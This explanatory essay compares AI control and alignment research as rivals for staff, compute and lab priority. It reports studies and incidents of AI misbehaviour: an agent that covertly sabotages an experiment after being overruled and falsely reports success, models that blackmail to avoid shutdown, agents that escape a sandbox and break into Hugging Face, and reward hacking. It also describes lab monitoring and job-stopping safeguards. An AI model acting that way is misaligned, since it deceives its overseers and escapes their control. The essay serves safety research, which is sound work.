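# Where AI control and alignment research compete for researchers, compute and lab priority

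## What control and alignment research are, and when they compete

AI control and alignment research are two branches of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment research aims to make models try to do what their developers intend, regardless of the safeguards around them. AI control aims to build safeguards that prevent unacceptable outcomes even if a model tries to subvert those safeguards. The large AI companies, usually called labs, do both, and since 2024 researchers have argued in public about how much effort each deserves.

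The distinction in its present form comes from *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a January 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group. They complained that technical researchers had mostly worked on alignment or had conflated it with control. They argued that the two are separate lines of defence, so a model plotting against its developers can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. They drew a comparison with company security. A careful company cannot guarantee that no employee is working for someone else, so it limits the damage that a few disloyal employees can do.

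Google DeepMind has adopted the same approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) presents training an aligned model as the first line of defense and measures that treat the model as an untrusted insider as the second. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety and alignment team, described the second line to Kahn (2026) in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*: "If the first line of defense—alignment—fails, how can we mitigate harm anyway?"

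### A coding agent that might sabotage its task

Suppose a lab lets an AI agent edit code, start training runs and report the results, and the agent would prefer that a particular experiment fail. Alignment research lowers the chance that the agent tries to spoil the experiment, and control lowers the chance that it succeeds if it does try.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulates roughly this situation. The agent worked on a fictional alignment project whose team wanted to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. According to the project's message history, the agent had objected and the project lead had overruled it. In the run the paper describes most fully, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro quietly disabled the intervention, let the training finish and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked pointed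 questions before release.

Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, did so in 1 of 20. Ten other models never did so in a total of 200 runs, though most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. These rates are not a reliable ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and tuned the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The simulation does show that a frontier model can covertly sabotage work when circumstances push it to.

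An aligned agent in that position would have done the job or refused openly. Control is about who checks the run against what the team approved, whatever the agent's motives. The project lead's questions were a crude control measure that worked only because the agent answered truthfully.

The risk of harm by this route is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. For example, if those chances are 10% and 20%, the risk is 2%, and halving either one reduces it to 1%.

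### Scheming, monitors, red-teaming and training signals

Scheming is a model's deliberate, hidden pursuit of goals its developers would reject. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, defines it as a combination of covertness (the system conceals its activities, objectives or abilities from human oversight) and misalignment (its goals differ from what its developers or deployers intend). Redwood Research meant something narrower, a model that chooses its actions to maximise its chance of eventually seizing power. The broader meaning covers the simulated agent, whose goal was to stop one experiment, but not the models that overrode the team and reported doing so.

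A monitor is a classifier or model that examines another model's activity and flags what looks dangerous. It usually reads trajectories, the full records of what an agent reasoned and did during a task. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a setup in which human reviewers then judge the flagged activity and decide how to respond. Monitors built with scheming in mind have mostly flagged more ordinary failures. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher, reports that by March 2026 monitors covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. They had not yet found a real case of sabotage or scheming, but they had found agents working around restrictions to get a task done. Google DeepMind had similar results when its prototype examined a million coding-agent tasks. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports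 that most flags came from agents that misread an instruction or were too eager to reach the user's goal.

Red-teaming means testing a safeguard by having people or models try to defeat it. In what Redwood Research calls a control evaluation, the red team stands in for a scheming model and looks for ways to cause an unacceptable outcome. The lab estimates how often those attempts would work. Alignment researchers also use red teams. Shah and colleagues describe stress tests in which the team tries to show that an assumption in an alignment plan is false.

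A training signal is the reward, feedback or data that shapes a model's behaviour during training. Much alignment research is about getting this signal right, and about the generalization of values, meaning how far trained dispositions carry over to situations unlike those in training. A detector of bad behaviour could supply a training signal or serve as a monitor, but using it for training may make it unreliable as a monitor. Shah and colleagues warn that a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning (training by reward), so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done so with several models. Its analyses found no clear decline in how well monitors could use the reasoning, though it still expects that enough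 of this grading would cause one.

### The objection that topics do not divide

In 2024 Mark Xu, who works on the Alignment Research Center's theoretical agenda, urged alignment researchers to think hard about switching to control, and guessed that an even split of people would be about right. The most important objection to describing the two fields as competing at all came from Rohin Shah, who replied in *Mark Xu's Shortform* that most research topics do not sort into "alignment" and "control", although Xu's proposal presumes they do.

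Shah's own sorting had a little at each end, such as the theory of debate between AI systems on the alignment side and cutting a model off from the internet on the control side. The middle was crowded:

- interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings;
- models that critique other models' output;
- most work on eliciting what a model knows;
- the search for inputs that make models misbehave;
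- anomaly detection;
- capability evaluations;
- work on keeping a model's written reasoning faithful to its real reasoning.

Greenblatt agreed, and had made the same point on a draft of Xu's post. Greenblatt thinks it is more useful to classify the reasons for believing a deployment is safe: either "the AI wouldn't do bad stuff" or it "couldn't do bad stuff without getting caught". The second is deliberately looser than "couldn't do bad stuff". Redwood Research counts catching a model in the act as a success for control, because a lab with proof of scheming is far more likely to stop and fix it. Xu had already conceded part of the objection, listing interpretability, oversight techniques and deliberately built examples of deceptive models as useful for both control and alignment.

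Shah had a smaller objection to Xu's definition of alignment as ensuring that AIs do what you want them to do. By that standard, control is a kind of alignment, because a lab that contains an unwilling model has got the behavior it wanted. Shah proposed defining alignment instead by what the model does independently of its surroundings, or by what it tries to do. Under either definition, a model that behaves well only because a monitor would catch it misbehaving is controlled but not aligned.

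The division by reasons also matches Shah and colleagues' classification of safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe. Two of their four types are arguments that the model could not cause harm, because it lacks the ability or because supervisors would notice and step in. The other two are arguments that it would not, because training gave it the right incentives or because researchers understand its workings well enough to certify it. An argument from supervision fails if the monitors collude with the model they watch. An argument from incentives requires showing that training covered the situations the model will meet in use, which nobody yet knows how to do.

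People disagree about which reason is easier to check. Redwood Research says control is, because a lab only has to measure what a model can do, whereas a model might fake good behaviour in an alignment test. A commenter made the same point on *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, a July 2026 forum post, and the post's author answered that a scheming model might use strategies quite unlike the red team's, in an environment quite unlike the test. The commenter replied that a lab can rerun control tests in the actual setting when the time comes. Rerunning them would help with the difference in environment, but less with the difference in strategies. To allow for such failures, Redwood Research would guess that the true chance of catastrophe from a scheming model is between 5% and 20% when an evaluation puts it below 1%.

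The labels "control" and "alignment" are used no more consistently now than in 2024. *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, a June 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, has "control" in its title but red-teams training interventions, which change the model itself.

Still, the objection has limits. Shah accepted that the distinction makes sense for the plan a lab will actually carry out, but complained that labs had said very little about their plans. Google DeepMind has since said more in its 2026 roadmap, which keeps alignment as the primary defence and adds control for the agents it uses internally. Shah's list also included clear cases at both ends as well as ambiguous ones in the middle. Another reply to Xu pointed out that "control" can mean either the goal of staying safe with a misaligned model or a method that makes near-worst-case assumptions about the model and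 in practice mostly ignores its internals. The method departs most from earlier research. Shlegeris agreed, and regretted having concentrated so heavily on the method. Counting papers under the two headings therefore can't show how much control and alignment compete, but particular projects may still be rivals.

### A test for competition

Two kinds of work compete only if they need the same scarce resource and the results of one do not also help the other.

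Suppose a researcher builds a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The researcher's time is scarce, but the probe can both help check whether training worked and run as a monitor, so the second condition fails. The first condition fails for researcher time when the choice is between a security engineer restricting which files an agent may open and a theorist working on debate. Neither person's work does much for the other's purpose, but the engineer could not do the theorist's job. Both conditions hold for a machine-learning researcher who can spend the next six months either on a system for routing flagged trajectories to reviewers or on experiments about how values generalize, so choosing one project takes those six months of work from the other.

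In most real cases, control and alignment research compete only partly. Suppose a lab moves 10 full-time equivalents (FTE, each the work of one person employed full time) from alignment research to control. If 70% (an invented figure) of what they now produce is as useful to alignment as their old work was, alignment research has lost 3 FTE, not 10. The size of any real conflict depends on that share at least as much as on the number of FTE moved, and published estimates of how many people work in each field do not include it.

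### Fixed and growing budgets

With a fixed safety budget, every person added to control comes from somewhere. The somewhere need not be alignment. The July 2026 post wants a much higher ratio of alignment to control work, and would get there by drawing people from other agendas, interpretability among them, while leaving control alone. (Shah, of course, counts interpretability as potentially either.)

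Other control work draws on money and staff from outside alignment research. Xu argued that control is close to what people already do to protect secrets from insiders, and Google DeepMind's plan supports this. Four Flynn, the company's vice president of security and privacy, presented the plan with Shah, and Kahn reports that it borrows heavily from conventional defences against malicious employees. A security engineer who joins such a project would probably not have done alignment research otherwise. A company also has reason to pay for control work that helps its products, whether or not it worries about scheming. Shah and Flynn say the research on a million coding tasks was instrumental in building a live monitor for the company's Gemini Spark agent, which helps staff respond to problems such as accidental data deletion.

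However, companies have commercial reasons to support both control and alignment research. One reply to Xu argued that AI companies already have good reason to work on control, because a controllable model is worth more, and that independent researchers should therefore do the work companies would neglect. A reply to the July 2026 post made nearly the same argument about near-term alignment, which companies support for both safety and competitive reasons. Both replies may be right. In either case, what matters is how the money would otherwise have been spent or what the researcher would otherwise have worked on, and a budget line marked "safety" doesn't show that.

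A larger budget does not increase every resource equally. Hiring ten security engineers gives a lab more staff but no more processors or executive time. Competition therefore has to be examined separately for researcher time, compute and lab priority. Researcher time includes the hours skilled people spend on experiments and on reading flagged trajectories. Compute is the processing power needed to run monitors on agents' work and to train and test models for alignment research.

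Lab priority is harder to quantify. It covers management attention, a place in the engineering queue and willingness to delay a release. Greenblatt and Shlegeris have suggested that a lab with one strong team and one weaker team should assign the strong one to control. Shah objected that this makes little sense for research that mostly helps both control and alignment. Greenblatt replied by narrowing the claim to a lab that expects dangerously powerful AI within about a year, not the years of research beforehand. Hiring helps little at that point, because the lab still has only one strongest team to assign.

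## Work that serves only one of the two

One can sort most of the work that safety teams do by asking whether it would still be worth doing if everyone knew the model was aligned, and whether it would still be worth doing if no safeguard could contain the model.

Cutting training jobs off from the internet is control work, because it would be pointless against a model that no safeguard could contain. A lab might want to do it even with an aligned model, since the model can still make mistakes and attackers can tamper with the software it runs. Searching an agent's reasoning for signs of deception is useful in fewer cases, because it is worth almost nothing if everyone knows the agent is honest. Honesty training, by contrast, matters most when nothing else would stop the model.

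These questions do not identify work that serves both control and alignment. Deception probes and honesty training would both be worth having even if no safeguard held, but a monitor can also use a deception probe. So classifying alignment work also requires asking whether a safeguard uses the result.

### Building and running the safeguards

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since described its control work in some detail. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) divides the company's safeguards into monitoring, security and alignment. The control side consists of monitoring, which detects concerning behavior, and security, which limits what a model can reach. Alignment makes harmful actions less likely.

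Isolating OpenAI's workloads took a lot of engineering. The company now runs model-written code in stronger sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what the code can do. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes virtual machines, which separate a job from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The aim is that breaking out of one job should not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. Right after the July incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

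OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated layers followed by a human response. The checks that need less compute run first. The first layer uses probes on the model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company tunes these to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If something looks wrong, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a last automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

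Somebody also has to connect these layers to every place where a model runs. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that the Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not switched on. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point.

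The replay was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that incident. A real case in September is better evidence. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

Detection is of little use if nobody can stop the job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, OpenAI's central service for stopping research jobs. Each job gets an identifier. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a monitor or a person orders a stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

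OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers write their own workload code and constantly change it, which makes that code a bad place for a critical protection. If Control Room goes down, every request fails. This is the safe choice, but it makes the company's research depend on the service, so engineers have to keep it running for as long as the models run.

The rest of the work is keeping records and responding to alerts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can trust them. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

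OpenAI then red-teams the whole arrangement by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to cross security boundaries, reach the internet or contact agents that the system is supposed to keep apart. The testing never ends because a new model may succeed where the last one failed.

### What a lab would need anyway

Much of this security work has little to do with scheming. OpenAI's sandbox rule covers all untrusted code, including code that no model wrote. It also covers software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. Reducing standing privileges and collecting security logs are normal precautions against intruders and careless employees. A company that stores valuable models would want these precautions even if everyone knew the models were aligned.

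Preventing misuse accounts for another part. OpenAI says it strengthened GPT-6 Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". A safeguard can block an attack on a hospital's network without determining whether the attack originated with the user or the model.

Labs also have a legal reason to do some of this work. OpenAI's governance framework covers frontier models under California and EU law. Its risk assessment and mitigation apply mainly to released models, but in some cases also to internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. A lab might therefore have to budget for such work even if its managers thought scheming was far-fetched.

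The strongest separate case for control is monitoring a lab's internal agents. Misuse teams mainly watch customers, and ordinary insider-threat programmes watch employees, so neither has much need to read the reasoning of an agent that is running a training experiment for a trusted researcher.

Monitoring is also useful when models are not scheming. The monitors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly caught agents that misread instructions or worked around restrictions to finish a task, and even an aligned model could misread instructions. But a monitor for honest mistakes does not have to withstand a model that is trying to fool it, so only control requires the extra testing and redesign needed for that. Similarly, an ordinary security test checks whether an outsider can get in, while red-teaming for control must also check what a capable model could do from inside, with the access its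 job gives it.

### Changing what the model learns

Alignment research works on the model itself. Much of it concerns the reward model, which provides the training signal by scoring the model's outputs. If the reward model gives a coding agent high scores for faking test results, training will teach the agent to fake them.

OpenAI is trying to make its reward models better at detecting and discouraging unsafe behavior across tasks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the source of the September guidelines, treats this as part of the safety documentation a training run should have. Some of the work is tedious. The Indian Express reports that this work includes cleaning the training data, both with AI agents and by hand, and adjusting automated graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment.

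Honesty training teaches a model to report accurately what it did, what it can do and what it does not know. This training would have helped in the simulated sabotage described earlier, because an honest agent would have told the project lead that it had disabled the intervention. A control team can't count on the model being honest, since the team has to plan for a model that lies.

Character training aims to give a model a settled set of values and a way of reasoning from them, instead of a separate rule for every situation. Anthropic describes the values it wants its Claude models to have in a document called Claude's constitution. Researchers study whether those values generalize to situations unlike the model's training, as in two experiments from 2026.

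### OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits

Earlier research found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated settings. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) examines whether good behavior spreads in the same way.

They chose 15 traits, among them truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model generated difficult conversations to test those traits in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier really exists. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer, and the model being trained earned reward for meeting them.

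These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mix. The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard mix. The researchers then ran both models on 53 public and internal evaluations that were independent of the trait data. These covered areas including deception, reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) and health advice.

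The trait-trained model did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains were statistically significant. The model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

That model was trained on conversations from all 12 domains. A variant trained only on health conversations is a stricter test of generalization. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. Fourteen of those gains were significant, and it did significantly worse on one evaluation. On a test of whether the model cheats when given impossible coding tasks, the score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Gains elsewhere were smaller, and the 3.7-point improvement on a general misalignment test could easily be chance. In the reverse experiment, a model whose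 trait data left out health and science still improved on health evaluations.

A further check showed that the rewards mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. Rewarding traits had significantly improved scores on seven of them.

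The trait-trained model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour. When the researchers told both models to play a harmful medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health and mental-health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Deliberate further training on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trait-trained model, especially outside medicine. However, the comparison model in that test had gone through no reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether the trait data or reinforcement learning in general reduced the damage.

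This is good evidence that rewarding a few traits can change behavior well outside the training data. It is weaker evidence about a scheming model, which might do well on many of the same evaluations because doing well would serve its goals. The training also improved medical advice, so a company could want it for its products alone.

### Anthropic's response to its blackmail tests

In one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios, a Claude 4 model reads company emails and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail that person. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why they did so and how to train models not to.

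They considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, training for capabilities had produced it as a side effect, or safety training had not covered the situation. They came to favor the last. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety data at the time came from chats without the tools an agent uses. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

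The team generated scenarios like those in the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did the right thing, and trained on them. This reduced the average rate of misbehavior across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the transcripts with Anthropic's reward model of the time worked even worse, apparently because its scores were a poor guide to what an agent should do in such a situation.

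The rate fell much further, to about 3%, when the transcripts showed the assistant reasoning about its values as well as making the right choice. A larger set of these transcripts brought it to about 1%.

The team then got the same improvement from a dataset that looked much less like the tests. In these conversations the user, never the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. The dataset had 3 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), one twenty-eighth the size of the larger set of temptations. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution more closely, the rate rose to 19%.

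In another set of experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. With a large, carefully built collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories involved anything as dramatic as blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

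An early OpenAI result points the other way. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers added documents about either aligned or misaligned AI to an intermediate stage of training. The documents affected behavior in tests close to the training material. But models trained on the two kinds of documents performed similarly in chat tests, and in agent tests neither differed from a model trained without the documents. The companies used different models and tests, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say how far documents alone will shape what an agent does.

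Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited set of situations, and they say their auditing cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action in others, even though it scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards that encourage cheating, and they still want aggressive monitoring during training.

### What a safeguard engineer can use

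Neither experiment would change a safeguard engineer's work much. For example, an engineer decides which internal services a coding agent may reach based on what the agent could do with each one if it tried to cause harm. A training method that makes the agent try less often helps the lab, but the engineer still has to restrict the same services.

The engineer also cannot turn the 1% from Anthropic's tests into an expected number of attempts, because the researchers designed the test scenarios to tempt the model, and ordinary coding tasks rarely do. The rate in daily use may be far lower, or the model may misbehave in some situation that nobody tested. OpenAI says in its November account that because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during the research phase, it relies heavily on security and sandboxing.

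One of Anthropic's findings is useful to a safeguard team, mainly as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. A team that used the blackmail score to decide how much access to give Sonnet 4.5 would have trusted it too much.

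Control work can likewise fail to help alignment research. Control Room can stop a job in 35 seconds, but it doesn't help a character researcher choose which stories to train on. It may make the researcher's experiments safer to run, and perhaps delay them while they move to the new system.

### What the two fields share

A lot of work still serves both control and alignment. Interpretability probes can show researchers what training has done to a model, and they are also the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system. Control teams can test their monitors on deliberately misaligned models, and alignment researchers can use the same models to study how bad behavior arises and spreads. The document training that Anthropic used to make Claude better behaved resembles a method from its earlier work on such models. Behavioral evaluations are the clearest case, since Anthropic says it wants its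 case studies of agent failures to help developers both measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. OpenAI also uses its monitor's output for both purposes, with one investigating agent looking for security incidents and another for behavior worth studying. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and, if so, whether its safeguards would notice. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which spent only about two hours on each entry, lists separate control and alignment-evaluation teams at Anthropic but a single team for both at Google DeepMind. Once the shared work and the security a lab would need anyway are excluded, the competition is mostly between making safeguards withstand a hostile model and improving what the model learns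 in training.

| Work | Whom it serves | Main resource |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of workloads | Control and ordinary security | Security and infrastructure engineers |
| Access limits and security logs | Mainly ordinary security; also control | Security engineers |
| Central system for stopping jobs | Mainly control; also ordinary incident response | Infrastructure engineers |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Mainly control; also catches honest mistakes and supplies cases for alignment research | Compute for running monitors |
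| Staffed review of alerts | Mainly control; also ordinary security | Skilled reviewers' time |
| Red-teaming with the model as the adversary | Control | Skilled testers' time and compute |
| Reward-model improvement | Alignment; also product quality | Machine-learning researchers and training compute |
| Honesty training | Alignment; also product quality | Machine-learning researchers and training compute |
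| Character training | Alignment | Researchers' time to design and check data |
| Research on generalization of values | Alignment | Researchers' time and compute for repeated training runs |
| Interpretability probes | Both | Interpretability researchers' time |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | Both | Researchers' time and training compute |
| Behavioral evaluations | Both | Researchers' time to design scenarios |

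## How many researchers each draws on, and how easily they switch

There is no reliable count of how many people work on control or alignment. The most detailed public attempt, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), counts staff by organisation and gives each organisation a single category. It puts technical AI safety at 604 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with only 11 under "AI control". Ten are at Redwood Research and one is at Luthien, a group founded in 2024.

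That figure covers people at organisations devoted to control, and much of the work happens elsewhere. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are classed under interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at the company, including teams for control, character and stress-testing alignment. The UK AI Security Institute's 50 people are classed under evaluations, although Arb lists the institute next to Redwood in its entry on control.

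The staff numbers are also guesses, which the analysis describes as intuitive, based on each organisation's team page, its people on LinkedIn and its published work. For labs such as Google DeepMind, the estimates rely partly on research agendas and papers, and include only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability. The analysis acknowledges that this could miss many people who work on safety some of the time.

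Several readers thought the numbers were too low. One believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18, not the 10 given in the analysis. Another reader noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upward since 2022, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. As an illustration, that would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that part of the revision came from a simpler way of modelling past years, so the revision is weak evidence that the current total is too low.

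An early version of the table also erred in the other direction by listing Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. The corrected table lists it once, with 30. This correction removed 20 FTE, nearly twice the number listed under AI control.

### How the ratio changes with the definition

The July 2026 forum post that favours alignment work starts from the same analysis and adjusts it. Its author estimates that about 40 of 750 FTE at established organisations work on control and about 180 on something that broadly looks like alignment, or 4.5 alignment researchers for every control researcher. Adding independent researchers, fellowship participants and university groups brings the totals to about 100 and 300 out of 1,500, which lowers the ratio to 3. The author based the adjustments only on what seemed reasonable.

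The ratio of alignment to control researchers in the original table depends heavily on which categories count as alignment and which as control. The table has no category called "alignment", but safety of language models, safety of reinforcement learning, multi-agent alignment, theory and a few smaller categories together have 138 FTE. Compared with the 11 FTE under control, that is about 12.5 to 1. Also counting the 21 FTE under AI security and the 4 under monitoring of models' written reasoning as control reduces the ratio to less than 4 to 1.

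Arb Research's guesses vary even more, because they cover research agendas instead of organisations. Arb puts control at 5 to 50 FTE. It puts "iterative alignment" (adjusting a model by optimising its outputs) at more than 500 "in some sense". Most of those people are in the labs' post-training teams, which turn a model trained on a mass of text into a usable assistant. Arb has separate entries for safeguards that run while a model is in use (at least 100 FTE) and for monitoring written reasoning (10 to 100).

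| Count and definition | Control FTE | Alignment FTE | Alignment FTE per control FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, "AI control" only (illustration) | 11 | 138 | 12.5 |
| The same, with AI security and reasoning monitoring as control (illustration) | 36 | 138 | 3.8 |
| July 2026 post, established organisations | 40 | 180 | 4.5 |
| July 2026 post, wider community | 100 | 300 | 3 |
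| Arb Research, "control" against "iterative alignment" (illustration) | 5–50 | Over 500 | 10 to over 100 |
| The same, with safeguards and reasoning monitoring as control (illustration) | 115–250 or more | Over 500 | Roughly 2 to 4 |

This comparison should probably exclude the 500 post-training staff. A lab needs them to make a product that follows instructions, and would employ most of them even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk. A funder who wanted more control research could not usefully hire them away from "alignment", and a safety manager usually could not reassign them. The July 2026 post's figure of 180 is a better guess at the number of people control and alignment compete for.

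Even that figure depends on how one classifies research that can serve both control and alignment. In the 2025 analysis, 412 of the 604 FTE (68%) are in three such categories: miscellaneous research, interpretability and evaluations. The ratios in the table's first two rows therefore cover less than a third of the people counted. For illustration, if one in ten of the people in those three categories worked mainly on control, control would have about 52 FTE instead of 11.

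Both surveys also leave out much of the security work that control needs. Arb deliberately excludes high-security data centres and automated cybersecurity. The 2025 analysis includes security firms such as Gray Swan AI, but at the labs it counts research teams. The engineers who built OpenAI's system for stopping jobs would probably appear in neither count. The surveys therefore undercount control most where it relies on people who were never alignment researchers.

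### A newer count of lab staff

A March 2026 column by Parmy Olson, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, gives a newer count for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to give Olson staff numbers, so Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at the four labs, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Arb's figures for the share of staff on safety teams are similar, from below 5% at one lab to below 1% at another.

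Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, three times as many as the 2025 analysis. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but the definitions also differ a lot. Glass.ai included people who keep AI tools secure or protect users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs for a reward. The three labs that responded still called the estimates too low, though none gave its own number. Anthropic said that safety work is spread across all its key teams.

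These objections are plausible, since a search of public profiles will miss an engineer whose job title doesn't mention safety. The column supports the view that the 2025 analysis undercounts safety staff at the labs, but it doesn't separate control from alignment, so it can't be used to work out the ratio between them. No newer count covers the months after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI expanded its monitoring and isolation.

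Headcount is a crude measure of effort. According to the column, one person was the primary author of Claude's 84-page constitution. Moving that person to control would have hurt alignment research far more than losing a typical full-time researcher.

### Which skills carry over

A researcher who builds a monitor for coding agents collects trajectories, trains or prompts a classifier and measures how often it misses bad behaviour. A researcher who studies the generalization of values prepares training data, trains models on it and measures how they behave in new situations. The values work needs more experience of training large models, and the monitoring work needs more thought about what a hostile model might try. Otherwise the two jobs have a lot in common, since both involve writing experimental code, choosing comparisons and checking whether surprising results are real.

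MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, divides its programme by skill in much the same way. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* puts control in the Empirical track with interpretability and scalable oversight (methods for supervising models on work that people cannot easily check). Theory and Systems Security are separate tracks in the list MATS (2026) published for autumn 2026. Applicants to the Empirical track take one or two standard tests of research taste and technical implementation. Only those who pass then rank the research streams they want to join, according to MATS.

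Some fellows choose between control and alignment later still. Anthropic's mentors run a joint stream that covers control, scalable oversight, deliberately misaligned test models, model internals and security. Fellows hear project pitches after they join, and MATS says their interests help determine which project they get. MATS describes a summer 2026 "megastream" in almost the same way. A fellow in either stream could end up on a control or alignment project without having applied specifically for either.

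This is good evidence that newcomers can do both kinds of empirical work. It is weaker evidence about senior researchers, who are valuable partly because they have spent years learning one set of tools. Someone who has designed reward models for five years could probably build a monitor, but might need months to learn how control researchers red-team one. No one has published an estimate of how long such a switch takes.

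Security engineering requires different skills from alignment research. An engineer who isolates training jobs needs to know about networks, permissions and virtual machines, but can do the work without ever having trained a model. An alignment researcher would usually need substantial retraining to do this work. The engineer might learn to run alignment experiments, but a lab short of security staff would have little reason to want that. In a recent analysis, nearly half of the AI-lab vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, listed information security skills, yet few programmes train people for AI security. For these engineers, control competes more with the lab's other security work than with alignment.

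Theorists would find it harder still to switch, and there are few of them. The 2025 analysis counts 4 FTE at the Alignment Research Center, the one group it labels theoretical, and 8 more in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. If all 12 moved to empirical control work, the number under "AI control" would double, and alignment would lose less than a tenth of the 138 FTE counted above, but that would include all of its theorists. Mark Xu called for researchers to consider switching, which would be hardest for theorists like Xu and easiest for those already running experiments on language models.

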